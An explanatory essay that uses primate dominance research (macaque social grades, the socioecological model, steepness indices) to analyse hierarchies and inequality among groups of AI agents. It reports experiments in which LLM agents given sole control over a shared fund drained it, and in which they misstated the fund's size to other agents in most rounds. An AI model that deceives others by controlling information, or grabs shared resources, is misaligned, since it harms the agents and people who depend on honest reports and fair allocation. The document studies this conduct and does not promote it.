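# What makes societies of AI agents despotic or egalitarian: causes known from primates and ways to limit dominance

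## Despotic and egalitarian societies, and how they are measured

Rhesus macaques and Tonkean macaques are closely related Asian monkeys that live in similar groups, with several adults of both sexes. In both species, females stay in the group they were born in and males leave when they mature. But when one female rhesus macaque attacks another, the lower-ranking female submits and rarely fights back, and the two rarely make peace afterwards. Tonkean females often counter-attack, and the opponents often return to friendly contact soon after the fight.

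In primatology, a *dominance relationship* is a stable pattern between two individuals in which one usually wins their contests and the other usually yields. All the dominance relationships in a group make up its *dominance hierarchy*. A *despotic* society has a steep, strictly enforced hierarchy, while an *egalitarian* one has a shallow hierarchy in which subordinates often win or fight back. These are two ends of a scale, and even a society at the egalitarian end usually has ranks. The same scale can describe groups of AI systems that work or learn side by side, where a few systems may end up with most of the computing power, the work or the influence over decisions. The causes that primatologists have proposed for despotism are a natural starting point for studying its causes in AI groups.

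Macaques are the standard case because the genus has up to 23 species and covers nearly the whole scale. According to *Tolerant macaque species are less impulsive and reactive*, the primatologist Bernard Thierry and his colleagues sorted them into four grades of "social style", from despotic (grade 1) to tolerant (grade 4), based on criteria including patterns of aggression and reconciliation. Rhesus and Japanese macaques are in grade 1, Assamese macaques in grade 2, Barbary and bonnet macaques in grade 3, and Tonkean, moor and crested macaques in grade 4.

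Some numbers give an idea of the tolerant end. In the data that Duboscq, Micheletta and colleagues (2013), in *Social Tolerance in Wild Female Crested Macaques*, brought together, captive Tonkean females met 59.6% of attacks from unrelated females with aggression of their own. Their "conciliatory tendency" was 47.9%. To get that figure, observers compare the minutes after a fight with a calm period involving the same two animals. They count the cases in which friendly contact came sooner after the fight, subtract those in which it came later, and divide by all cases. The wild crested macaques that Duboscq and colleagues followed for 2,480 hours counter-attacked less, in about 27% of conflicts, and observers of one group of moor macaques, which people fed, saw no counter-attacks at all. All three species are in grade 4. A grade is therefore a profile across many traits, and one trait can sit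 well outside it. (Why the traits tend to vary together is a question about inherited temperament.)

### How AI agents can come to have ranks

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. An *LLM agent* is such a model working in a loop. Software supplies a goal and a description of the situation, the model writes an action (a search, a piece of code, a message to another agent), and the software carries out the action and returns the result. The numbers inside the model usually stay fixed during this loop. When they do, an agent's rank in a group must come from its training, its instructions, its tools or the record of earlier exchanges that it can read.

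In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the agent's numerical parameters so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. In *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, several agents learn together, each adjusting to raise its own reward or a shared one, so which actions bring one agent the most reward depends on what the others have learned so far. Agents trained this way can learn a hierarchy that nobody programmed. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained groups of six small neural networks. The program paired the agents at random and showed each one only its opponent's identity. Each pair played a single round of a game. After 512 such episodes, the algorithm updated all six networks, and play resumed.

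Neither sort of agent eats or bears young, but the resources they share can still run short. The survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025) reports that LLM agents compete when their resources are limited or their goals conflict. The clearest example of a scarce resource is computing power. According to *QoS-Aware Token Scheduling and Private Data Valuation for Multi-Modal Agentic Networks* (2026), decentralised AI networks have to allocate quotas, because an agent that monopolises the resource can cause outages for the rest. Tasks can also be scarce when an agent's future work depends on a record it can build only by getting work now.

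Influence is less obvious, and probably more important for language models, because much of their joint work involves settling on an answer. Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, had two copies of one model rate the sentiment of film reviews, then introduced one as a senior expert and team leader and the other as a junior trainee. Each saw the other's rating and could revise its own. The "junior" copy moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials and the "senior" copy in 24%. Because the copies were identical, the labels alone produced the gap. When Barkett paired two different models and gave the high status to the weaker one, the gap disappeared and both deferred about 75% of the time. The models (GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo) were small and are now old, so the percentages may not carry over to current systems. Rank can also take the form of an agent's position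 in a network. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026), agents that chose their own contacts formed networks around a few central members, who in some applications were not the most capable.

### The game of Chicken

Suppose two coding agents both need to change the same file. If both go ahead, their edits collide and both lose work. If both hold back, nothing gets done. Each would prefer to go ahead while the other holds back. Game theorists call this structure *Chicken*, and biologists call it the hawk-dove game. In the version that Rachum and colleagues used, an agent that goes ahead while the other holds back gets 5, and the other gets −2. Each gets 0 if both hold back and −10 if both go ahead.

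An agent does better by pressing if its opponent yields (5 rather than 0) and by yielding if its opponent presses (−2 rather than −10). The game therefore has two stable outcomes in which one agent presses and the other yields, and each agent prefers the one in which it presses. Two agents have a dominance relationship when they habitually reach the same one of these outcomes. Rachum and colleagues measured how often each agent pressed against the other, and counted it as dominance when the two rates differed by more than 0.55.

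The payoffs also show why dominance is hard to judge as good or bad. If two agents have no way of telling who should yield, the only symmetric equilibrium is for each to press at random with probability 5/13, about 38%. They then collide in roughly 15% of rounds, and each averages −0.77. A dominance relationship ends the collisions and earns the pair a combined 3 points a round, but all of the gain goes to the dominant agent. The subordinate gets −2, less than the −0.77 it averaged without the relationship, and it cannot improve its result alone, because pressing against an opponent that always presses would give it −10. Taking turns would also earn the pair 3 points a round, or 1.5 each on average. So in this game the pair benefits from having any rule about who yields, whether or not it always favours the same agent. This matters for the idea of *harmful dominance*, meaning dominance that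 lowers the group's results or takes from subordinates without a gain to the group's task.

### Linearity, directional consistency and steepness

Hierarchies are built from contests between two individuals at a time. *Whither dominance?* (Altschul, 2024) calls these contests the computational basis of hierarchies. It also distinguishes rank, which can change with circumstances, from dominance as a personality trait, which is fairly stable over a lifetime. The measures below concern rank and start from a table with one row and one column for each member of the group. Each cell records how often the row's member beat the column's.

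*Linearity* is the extent to which the relationships form one consistent order without cycles. If A dominates B and B dominates C, then A should dominate C. The usual index, Landau's *h*, begins by counting how many others each member dominates. Call that count V, in a group of N. Then

h = 12 / (N³ − N) × the sum over all members of (V − (N − 1)/2)².

The linearity index is 1 when the hierarchy is perfectly linear and 0 when every member dominates the same number of others. A corrected version, *h′*, allows for pairs that observers never saw interact. The index does not measure how decisively members win, so winning 51 of 100 contests against an opponent counts the same as winning all 100.

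The *directional consistency index* accounts for how lopsided the results are within each pair. If H is the total number of contests in the group won by the more frequent winner in each pair, and L is the total won by the other member, the index is (H − L) / (H + L). It is 1 if the usual winner always wins, and 0 if every pair splits its contests evenly.

*Steepness* is how much success in contests changes from one rank to the next. Primatologists used the word loosely until *Measuring and testing the steepness of dominance hierarchies* (de Vries, Stevens and Vervaecke, 2006) gave it a formula. The method uses *David's score*, which credits an individual more for beating a strong opponent than for beating a weak one. The score is w + w₂ − l − l₂. For each member, w is the sum of the proportions of contests it won against each opponent, and w₂ is the same sum with each proportion multiplied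 by that opponent's w. The terms l and l₂ are calculated the same way from losses. In a group of N members, de Vries and colleagues rescale the score by adding N(N − 1)/2 and dividing by N, so that every score lies between 0 and N − 1. They then plot the scores against rank and fit a straight line. Steepness is the slope of that line without its minus sign. It is 0 if rank makes no difference to success and 1 if the higher-ranked member always wins.

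Many recent studies start instead from *Elo ratings*, best known from chess, in which the winner of each contest takes points from the loser. *Dominance relationships and coalitionary aggression against conspecifics in female carrion crows* describes a typical procedure, in which every bird starts at 1,000 and the researchers repeat the calculation 1,000 times with the contests in random order, because the order affects the result. Researchers can then judge steepness by how the dominant animal's chance of winning changes with the gap in rank. As *Aggressiveness predicts dominance rank in greylag geese* explains, this chance rises quickly to 1 as the gap widens in a steep hierarchy, but stays near 0.5 in a flat one.

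In a made-up example, two groups of four have the same rank order, A over B over C over D, and every pair meets equally often. The higher-ranked member of any pair wins 95% of contests in one group and 60% in the other.

When all pairs have met, the weighted terms in David's score cancel, and the rescaled score is the sum of a member's win proportions. In the 95% group, A's score is 3 × 0.95 = 2.85. B wins 5% of its contests with A and 95% of those with C and D, so its score is 0.05 + 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.95. C scores 1.05 and D scores 0.15. Each score is 0.9 lower than the one above it, so the steepness is 0.9. In the 60% group, the scores are 1.8, 1.6, 1.4 and 1.2, and the steepness is 0.2. Linearity is 1, its maximum, in both groups, since A dominates three others, B two, C one and D none.

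Directional consistency is also 0.9 and 0.2, but only because every pair in a group has the same odds. In a group of three agents where A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, no contest goes against the pair's usual winner, so directional consistency is 1. But all three agents have the same score, so steepness is 0, and linearity is also 0.

### Steep dominance and unequal outcomes

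None of these indices measures how much each member of a group ends up with. Economists measure how unequal those shares are with the *Gini coefficient*, which is the sum of the absolute differences between every pair of members' shares, divided by N times the total. It is 0 when all shares are equal and approaches 1 when one member of a large group has everything. If each contest in the example above gave the winner one unit, the Gini coefficient would be 0.375 in the 95% group and 0.083 in the 60% group.

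| Measure | What it compares | Higher rank wins 95% | Higher rank wins 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Who dominates whom | 1 | 1 |
| Directional consistency | Contests with and against the usual winner | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Steepness | Success from one rank to the next | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Gini coefficient, one unit per win | What each member ends up with | 0.375 | 0.083 |

The link in the last row is easy to break. Suppose the steep group fights over only a tenth of its resources and shares the rest equally. The Gini coefficient drops to about 0.04, although contests are as lopsided as before. Or suppose the shallow group's entire budget goes to whichever member has the most wins. A then gets everything despite having only a modest edge, and the coefficient rises to 0.75, the highest possible for four members.

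Steeper hierarchies do not seem to bring high-ranking animals greater benefits in real primates either. Huang, Arlet and colleagues (2024), in *Relationship between dominance hierarchy steepness and rank-relatedness of benefits in primates*, expected high rank to bring greater gains in food, matings, births and surviving infants in groups with steeper hierarchies. They collected 153 data points from 27 species and calculated steepness in four ways. Steepness did not help to predict the benefits of rank in any of their eight statistical models, even when they restricted the data to clearly linear hierarchies. One explanation they offer is that subordinates avoid competing with dominants, for instance by feeding at poorer sites where they are left alone, and so can eat reasonably well even if they lose nearly every fight.

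Inequality without contests is just as easy to find among AI agents. *Music Lab* was an experiment in which people chose songs, with or without seeing what others had chosen. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes a rerun with LLM agents and 48 songs. When the agents chose independently, the Gini coefficient of the songs' market shares averaged 0.446 across 13 populations of agents. It rose to 0.706 when the agents had weak information about each other's choices and to 0.794 when the information was strong. This inequality came from the agents' choices, without any contests between songs.

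The same can happen when agents divide a resource. In one of the games in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), each agent receives a share of a fixed capacity in proportion to its bid. If three agents bid 6, 3 and 1 for 100 hours of computing, they get 60, 30 and 10 hours. The shares are very unequal, although no agent gave way to another in a contest. Inequality can also come directly from the rules. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports simulations in which the experimenters made one agent king, without any contest for the position, and let it take from a common pool without limit. With some models, the king emptied the pool within the first few rounds.

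One weakness of the Gini coefficient is that it depends on what researchers choose to count. *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (2026) gives two figures for the same system on the same day. The coefficient was 0.745 for the "nodes" that agents had created and 0.582 for rewards after taxes and refunds. The uncertainty is large (0.57 to 0.84 for nodes, 0.41 to 0.72 for rewards), so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Still, anyone describing how unequal that economy was would need to specify whether they meant activity or income.

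Describing how despotic a group of agents is takes at least two numbers, one for how lopsided its contests are and one for how unequal the agents' shares are. Dominance may be doing little damage if contests are lopsided but shares are even. When shares are unequal without lopsided contests, restraining agents that bully others will not address the cause.

### What steepness picks up besides dominance

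Recent evidence strengthens a more basic worry about the contest measures. *Dominance hierarchies are structured similarly in females and males across primate groups* (Spicher, Huchard and Lukas, 2026) compared male and female hierarchies using 156 tables of contests from 80 studies, covering 38 species. It found no difference between the sexes in steepness, linearity or directional consistency, but all three measures shifted with group size or with how much the observers had recorded.

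Steepness rose with the number of recorded interactions and with group size, and fell when more pairs had no recorded interactions. Linearity also fell when more pairs had none, but unlike steepness, it was lower in larger groups. Directional consistency fell as records grew longer, presumably because a longer record is more likely to include an occasional win by the lower-ranking animal. A primatologist comparing a large, closely watched group with a small, lightly watched one would therefore tend to find a steeper hierarchy in the large group, even if the animals behaved identically.

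Steepness tends to come out lower when fewer contests are recorded, partly because of how it is calculated. A single win doesn't show that A always beats B, so De Vries and colleagues correct each proportion of wins for chance by adding half a win to each side. One win out of one then counts as 0.75, and five out of five as 0.917. This is sensible, but it moves pairs with few recorded contests closer to equality. In one of their invented examples, five animals have a steepness of 0.52. Multiplying every win and loss by five leaves the proportions unchanged but raises the steepness to 0.79. Spicher and colleagues used a different method, based on Elo ratings, that also takes account of uncertainty. When they halved all the counts in eight chimpanzee tables, steepness fell in seven.

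That test shows that the amount of data matters by itself, but not that it explains everything. Animals that fight more often may really have steeper hierarchies if winning makes further wins more likely and losing makes further losses more likely, a possibility Spicher and colleagues take seriously. They also found that females of closely related species have hierarchies of similar steepness. That would be odd if the measure were pure noise, though related species also tend to live in groups of similar size.

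Spicher and colleagues' result weakens Huang and colleagues' earlier finding that steepness does not predict who benefits. Huang and colleagues had argued that poor measurement was unlikely to explain their finding, because four methods agreed and one of them, Bayesian Elo, was reputed to work well with sparse data. Spicher and colleagues used the same method and found that its estimates varied with the number of interactions. Measurement error could therefore have hidden a true link between steepness and benefits. Contests and outcomes are still distinct by definition, but how far they diverge in wild primates is less certain than it seemed in 2024.

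Steepness also doesn't reliably separate the macaque grades. Some comparisons found steeper hierarchies in rhesus than in Tonkean macaques, as expected, but when Duboscq and colleagues plotted steepness across all four grades, the values varied so much within grades, and even within species, that there was no clear pattern. Counter-attacks and reconciliation, which the grades are partly based on, separated the tolerant species from the despotic ones much better.

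Dominance is easier to measure in AI agents than in primates because the operator of a group of agents can log every exchange. A primatologist in the field sees only some interactions, so she cannot tell a pair that never fights from a pair that fights out of sight. In an experiment, the operator can make every pair of agents meet equally often. With logs from a working system, she can sample the same number of contests from each pair before calculating steepness, and compare groups of the same size. She can also repeat the chimpanzee test on her own data by discarding half the contests and recalculating steepness. If steepness drops, the record is too short to support a comparison.

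Researchers with complete logs must still decide what counts as a contest. For one group of 15 crested macaque females over the same months, Duboscq and colleagues got a steepness of 0.42 from fights with a clear loser and 0.69 from cases in which one female simply moved away as another approached. The first figure excludes more than half of all aggressive encounters because they had no clear loser. The same difficulty arises with logs of LLM agents. An agent might give way in most arguments about an answer but keep its place in the queue for computing time, so the two kinds of contest need separate tables. Pairs that do not interact also matter. If an agent stops asking for a resource because it always loses, the log will show no contests, even though the agent's silence may be the clearest sign of dominance.

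With such a rule, we can also calculate steepness from published results. If we count each move by one of Barkett's two copies towards its partner as a lost contest, the senior copy won 59 contests for every 24 it lost, which gives a steepness of about 0.42. This is closer to the invented group where the higher rank wins 60% of contests (steepness 0.2) than to the one where it wins 95% (0.9).

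## Resources that a few can control

Two species of squirrel monkey, one in Peru and one in Costa Rica, live in groups of similar size, eat similar food and face similar danger from predators. Peruvian females have clear ranks and form alliances against one another, while Costa Rican females do neither. Contests over food are more than 70 times as common in Peru. The two habitats differ most clearly in their fruit trees. Peruvian females feed in fairly large trees that are worth fighting over. Costa Rican females feed in dense stands of small trees with tiny crops, where driving another female out of a tree gains almost nothing because the next tree is as good.

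*The evolution of female social relationships in nonhuman primates* (Sterck, Watts and van Schaik, 1997) uses this comparison to support the *socioecological model*, which explains the ranks of female primates by how their food is distributed. The model starts with females because food and predators limit how many young they can raise, whereas males compete mainly for mates. If something like it holds for AI agents, their hierarchies should depend on whether some agents can keep others from getting the resources they need.

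### From predators to ranks

*Ecological Models of Female Social Relationships in Primates* (Isbell and Young, 2002) compares successive versions of the model. In 1980, Richard Wrangham proposed that females stay with their relatives because together they can defend rich patches of food against other groups. In 1989, Carel van Schaik made predators the main reason for living in groups, and separated competition within a group from competition between groups. In 1997, Sterck and her co-authors named four types of society and added further causes, such as the danger that males will kill infants.

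The reasoning starts with the safety of living in groups. More animals can watch for predators, and when a predator takes one animal, each member of a large group is less likely to be the victim. *Social Evolution in Primates* (van Schaik, 1996) reports that females live in groups in 42 of 53 sets of related species that are active by day, and in none of the sets active at night.

Animals that feed together compete for food in one of two ways. In *scramble competition*, no animal can keep others away from the food, and each loses only what others have already eaten. In *contest competition*, some animals can exclude others. Scramble competition is most common when patches of food are poor, widely scattered, or large enough for the whole group to feed in. Contest competition arises over clumped, medium-sized patches, which have room for only some of the group.

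Under scramble competition, a strong female eats no better than a weak one. How much she eats depends on how many others she feeds with, so her best response to hunger is to move to a smaller group. Under contest competition, females who win get more food and so raise more surviving young. A female then benefits from fighting, establishing who yields to whom, and recruiting allies. Relatives make the best allies because helping them also spreads the genes she shares with them, so she should stay in the group where she was born. The expected result is a hierarchy that is despotic and *nepotistic* (favouring relatives), with female relatives ranking close together.

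Groups can also contest food with other groups. Combining the two levels gives the four types that Sterck and colleagues predict:

| Contest within the group | Contest between groups | Do females stay? | Predicted relationships | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | No | Egalitarian | Mountain gorillas, Thomas langurs |
| Weak | Strong | Yes | Egalitarian | Patas monkeys, most guenons |
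| Strong | Weak | Yes | Despotic and nepotistic | Most macaques, savannah baboons |
| Strong | Strong | Yes | Nepotistic but tolerant | Tonkean and crested macaques |

### Why outside rivals should make dominants tolerant

The last row shows that, surprisingly, adding a second kind of conflict makes relationships milder. Van Schaik's explanation is that subordinates can withhold support. A group needs its low-ranking members when it fights another group, but a female who gets little of the food has little reason to fight.

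A made-up example shows when a dominant gains by sharing. Two groups dispute a tree with 100 units of fruit. The dominant female's group has a 40% chance of winning without her subordinate and 60% with her, but fighting uses up energy worth 4 units of fruit to the subordinate. If the subordinate expects a share *s* of the fruit, joining raises her expected meal by 0.2 × 100 × *s*, which exceeds 4 only when *s* is above 20%. The dominant expects 40 units if she keeps everything and 0.6 × 80 = 48 if she gives up a fifth. But if the subordinate's help raised the chance of winning only to 50%, she would want 40% of the fruit, leaving the dominant with an expected 30 units, less than she would get by keeping everything. Competition with other groups therefore protects subordinates only when their help raises the chance of winning substantially.

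There is little evidence for this part of the model. In 1997, Sterck and colleagues knew of only one detailed field study of a tolerant species, the crested macaque of Sulawesi. Its groups compete with each other in lean seasons, which fits the prediction, but one species is not enough to show that this competition caused the tolerance.

### The cost of leaving

A subordinate that can easily join another group does not have to tolerate much mistreatment. In the model, however, contest competition makes leaving hard. A female who leaves a despotic group loses her allies, and the females she tries to join resist newcomers. Leaving is practical only when a whole set of relatives splits off together. Before that happens, groups grow well beyond the best size, and crowding intensifies the contests over food. Sterck and colleagues describe this as a cycle that females cannot easily escape.

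Some populations appear to have entered the cycle at a different point. Where people have broken up forests and removed predators, monkeys fill the available habitat, so a female who leaves her group has nowhere to go. Hanuman langurs, a leaf-eating species, live in such places in India. Females there form linear hierarchies, and rank strongly affects how many young they raise, although they lack the alliances and formal signals of submission that, under the model, should accompany despotism. Difficulty in leaving a group may thus be enough to produce a steep hierarchy even without nepotism.

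Isbell and Young argue that females stay at home mainly because travel exposes them to predators and hostile strangers, and that groups of relatives form as a by-product. They think alliances come later, and only where they help females take food. Among guenons, a group of African monkeys, most females stay in their birth group but have weak hierarchies and few alliances within it. Sterck and her co-authors think these females stay because they need relatives in fights with other groups. Isbell and Young think they stay because leaving is dangerous, and that their hierarchies are weak because their food is hard to take from another animal. On either account, staying with relatives is not enough to make a society despotic.

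In some species, members of a group split into smaller parties and meet again later. According to *The evolution of male–female dominance relations in primate societies*, this eases competition for food compared with living in a stable group.

### Testing the model

Comparisons between closely related populations give the model its best support. Savannah baboons in East Africa, where some food is concentrated in patches, drive one another off food 61 times as often per head as baboons in mountain grassland, where food is scattered. Only the savannah females have clear ranks and alliances. But the mountain population also lacks predators, so food is not the only difference. A study within one group of Japanese macaques avoids that problem. High rank helped most when the animals fed in small, rich patches that were far apart.

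Experimental results are less clear. When researchers gave highly clumped food to female hamadryas baboons, which normally lack strong dominance relationships, the females formed a linear hierarchy. But subordinates still often directed aggression at dominants, and no formal signals of submission appeared. Captive primates generally keep the social structure typical of their species, even when their keepers change how food is supplied. Sterck and colleagues suggest that animals may need to learn some social behaviour while young, or may be unable to develop the predicted response. This could explain why the experiments failed, but it also makes the model harder to refute.

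If contests over food produce despotism, species whose females fight more often should have more one-sided relationships. Koenig, Scarry and colleagues (2013) tested this more broadly in *Variation in Grouping Patterns, Mating Systems, and Social Structure*, comparing rates of aggression between females with the directional consistency index in 22 wild groups from 16 species. Aggression explained only about 10% of the variation in the index. If there were no real link, chance would produce a relationship at least that strong about one time in seven. A second analysis, which accounted for the tendency of related species to resemble each other, also found no significant link.

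Most of the variation was between lineages. Macaques, baboons and their close relatives had very consistent relationships, whatever their rate of aggression, while South American monkeys and leaf-eating monkeys had much less consistent ones. Such differences between lineages may themselves be a cause of despotism. When Koenig and colleagues analysed macaques, baboons and their relatives separately from all the other primates, consistency rose with the rate of aggression in both sets, as the model predicts. Neither result was quite statistically significant, and the set of other primates included only eight groups. They conclude that the model may explain differences within a lineage better than differences across all primates.

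The general version of the model failed this test, but the test examined only a middle step in the model's causal chain. It did not measure food, and it counted aggression in every context because too few studies had recorded aggression over food separately. A settled hierarchy may also have little open aggression if subordinates move away before a fight starts. The directional consistency index has since proved less reliable than Koenig and colleagues thought, because it falls when observers record more contests.

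Comparing the sexes raises another difficulty. Spicher and colleagues did not find steeper hierarchies among males than among females, and they contrast this result with the classic theory that the sexes compete in different ways. One might expect steeper hierarchies among males because matings are easier to monopolise than most food, and *How socio-ecological factors influence the differentiation of social relationships* counts both reproduction and food among the resources that animals contest within groups. If different resources produce equally steep hierarchies, the type of resource cannot fully explain how steep they are.

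The evidence supports only the modest claim that food a few animals can control makes contests more common and high rank more useful. This pattern is clearest when we compare closely related species. How steep the hierarchy becomes also depends on the species and on how much an animal loses by leaving its group.

### What AI agents can keep from each other

For AI agents, the counterparts of food include computing time, money to spend on outside services, permission to use a tool, and an early place in a queue. The way these resources are allocated determines whether agents compete for them by scramble, by contest, or not at all. Agents scramble for a shared budget if they all draw on it until it runs out. They can contest it if one agent can reserve the money or block another's spending. If each agent has its own fixed allowance, they do not compete for the money.

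Primatologists have identified some of the physical conditions that let one animal control food. Isbell and Young describe an experiment in which researchers gave captive rhesus macaques two pieces of apple at a time. When the pieces were at least five metres apart, even the most dominant animals could not keep others from both. The time it takes to finish the food at a site also matters, because a higher-ranking animal can take over food only if some is left when it arrives. Similarly, an agent with the power to cancel jobs can take most of the value of a processor that another agent has reserved for eight hours, but almost none of the value of a request that finishes in a second.

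A monkey can guard only what is nearby, but distance hardly limits software. An operator can change one setting and let an agent exclude all the others from a database of any size. An assessment of a group of AI agents should therefore examine who can reserve, delay or cancel the use of each resource before it considers how much of the resource there is.

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind trained pairs of agents to collect apples in a simple video game. Each agent could also fire a beam that removed the other from play for a while, though firing itself earned no reward. The agents learned to gather side by side and seldom fired when apples grew back quickly, but they learned to fire much more often when apples were scarce. Scarcity had this effect because the beam let one agent exclude the other. Without the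 beam, the agents could only have raced for the apples. The experiment measured aggression but did not establish whether one agent came to dominate.

*A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model of Common-Pool Resource Appropriation* (Perolat et al., 2017) examines inequality among agents that share apples. The apples grew back faster when more of them remained nearby, so overharvesting could wipe out a patch permanently. As the agents became good at gathering, they at first stripped the patches. Later they learned to remove competitors by hitting them with a beam, which left fewer harvesters and gave the apples time to regrow. On some maps, walls made patches easier to guard. Exclusion could therefore benefit the group by preserving the apples, while also making the harvest less equal.

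In GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, LLM agents shared a fishery, a pasture or an environment they could pollute. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* reports that only a small fraction of the models sustained the resource, mostly because the others failed to reason about the long-term effects of what they took. Because all the agents had equal rights, GovSim could not show what happens when one agent has more control than the rest.

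### The experiment with human kings

The design for studying unequal control came from experiments with people. For *Bosses and Kings*, Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) recruited 280 students and put them in anonymous groups of four, each of which played only once. In the common-pool games, a group began with a fund of 120 dollars. For every 3 dollars a player took out, the player received 1 dollar and the other 2 disappeared. The four players then split whatever remained equally.

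A player who took 3 dollars from the fund therefore kept 1 dollar and lost 75 cents from their quarter share of the fund, a net gain of 25 cents. Each of the other three players lost 75 cents. A purely selfish player should take as much as possible, although the group would earn the most, 120 dollars, if nobody took anything.

In the equal version, all four players chose at the same time and could take up to 30 dollars each. In the "boss" version, three players chose first, and the boss chose after seeing what was left, with the same limit of 30. In the "king" version, the last player could take everything that remained.

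In the common-pool game, a boss, who moved last, made no detectable difference to the group's earnings. A king, who moved last and also had an unlimited right to take, reduced them sharply. The three players who moved before the king (the "peasants") also left less in the fund than players did in the equal game.

Cox and colleagues also ran versions in which the money began as each player's private property and players chose how much to contribute to a shared fund. The possible payoffs and the kings' power were the same, but kings took far less from the fund. The researchers attribute this to reciprocity. To a king, money in a fund that began empty looks like a gift from the peasants, whereas money missing from a fund that began full looks like something the peasants have taken.

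### Kings and bosses among language models

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Abhilekh Borah turned the common-pool game into a simulation of up to twelve rounds. All four agents in a group ran on the same language model. After each round, the money left in the pool doubled, up to the original 120 dollars. If less than 12 dollars remained, the pool was gone for good. A full pool therefore recovered completely if the group took no more than 60 dollars a round.

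Borah tested eleven models in equal, boss and king versions. In a fourth version, the king could also announce a false figure for the size of the pool before the peasants chose. Each model played each version five times. The table shows how many of the five runs lasted all twelve rounds for the six models the study covers in most detail.

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who can misreport |
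|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Across all eleven models, the share of runs that survived fell by 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who could misreport. The comparison is clearest for GPT-5, whose bosses took more than an equal share of the sustainable harvest in every round, yet the pool survived every time because nobody could take more than 30 dollars. Under a king, who had no such limit, the pool lasted fewer than four rounds on average.

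Letting one agent move last could do damage even if that agent had no extra right to take. GPT-4o-mini kept the pool going in every equal game but lost it whenever there was a boss, who moved last. Its three workers also took more than an equal share of the sustainable harvest in 59% of their choices, which GPT-4o-mini never did in the equal game. Peasants helped empty the pool in other groups too. In the first round of the king game, o4-mini's peasants took an average of 81 of the 120 dollars before the king moved.

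The words "king" and "peasant" might have prompted the models to act out a familiar story, so Borah repeated the king game with two models, using neutral names for the roles. GPT-4o-mini still lost the pool in every run, with the last mover taking 98% of what it found, and GPT-4o again kept the pool going in every run. For these two models at least, the rules of the game mattered more than the names of the roles.

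### A king that harms itself

The greediest kings reduced even their own earnings. In an average first round, GPT-4o-mini's peasants left about 76 dollars in the pool, and the king took 73. Under the payoff rule, that earned the king about 25 dollars and ended the game. If the king had taken 15 dollars each round and the peasants had continued as before, the pool would have refilled every time. The king would have earned about 20 dollars a round, or 242 over twelve rounds.

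A selfish king who plans ahead would therefore protect the pool until the last round and then take everything. GPT-4o's kings came close to this, taking little in the early rounds and a large share at the end. So restraint for most of the game is weak evidence that a king cares about the peasants, though Borah found that GPT-4o's written reasoning as king often mentioned the group's welfare.

Several models could solve the problem when asked directly but did not apply the solution as kings. In separate tests, all six models chose the more profitable long-term plan at least 92% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini always picked a sustainable amount to take. In the game, however, one GPT-4o-mini king reasoned that 78 dollars remained and that taking 72 would maximise its payoff, as if there were no next round.

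These kings' dominance harmed everyone, including the kings themselves, and greed alone does not explain it. In the usual picture of despotism, by contrast, dominants gain at the expense of subordinates.

Kings also used their control over information, misstating the size of the pool in 108 of 115 rounds across the six models. Most gave too low a figure, which encouraged the peasants to take less and left more for the king. GPT-4o's kings gave a false figure in all 40 rounds, although they had been the most restrained when they could not misreport. Exclusive access to information can itself be a resource, and an agent that seems safe when it controls a budget may behave differently when it also reports the balance.

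### Were the models greedier than people?

Borah concludes that GPT-4o's kings were the closest to human ones, and that smaller models' kings took three to four times as much as human kings did. This comparison appears to rest on a misreading of Cox and colleagues, who state that human kings took 18.16 dollars on average. Their graph measures kings' choices relative to the 30 dollars that a peasant could take, so the average king took about 48 dollars. Only this larger figure fits their finding that groups with kings earned less in the common-pool game than in the version with private property.

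The figure for human peasants, 13.41 dollars, likewise describes what each of them left out of a possible 30. Together, the three left the king about 70 dollars, of which he took 69%. Put on the same footing, the first-round results look quite different:

| King | Average taken (dollars) | Share of what the peasants left |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.60 | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 17.40 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | 25.80 | 35% |
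| People | 48.16 | 69% |
| o4-mini | 28.80 | 74% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 60.00 | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.60 | 96% |

Kings from four of the six models took much less than people did, although o4-mini's took a slightly larger share of what they found. GPT-4o-mini's kings took about one and a half times the human amount, not four times. Even the corrected comparison is uneven, because the human kings played a single round and had no future harvest to protect, while the language models had been told that eleven rounds might follow. That incentive could explain the models' restraint, and it makes emptying the pool at once look worse for a model than for a person playing a single round.

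### Power that nobody had to win

Borah's experiment shows what some models do with control, but not how an agent might gain it or how steep a hierarchy the agents would have formed by themselves. The king had control from the start and no peasant could challenge it, so the experiment left out the contest that the socioecological model describes.

Borah reports a strong correlation across models (−0.86): the larger the share the leader took, the sooner the pool ran out. Part of this correlation follows from the rules, because a leader that takes nearly everything ends the game. The study also ran few games, so a survival rate of 40% means two games out of five, and the models it tested are now out of date. Newer models did not reliably show more restraint, since the pool lasted under GPT-4o but not under the newer GPT-5.

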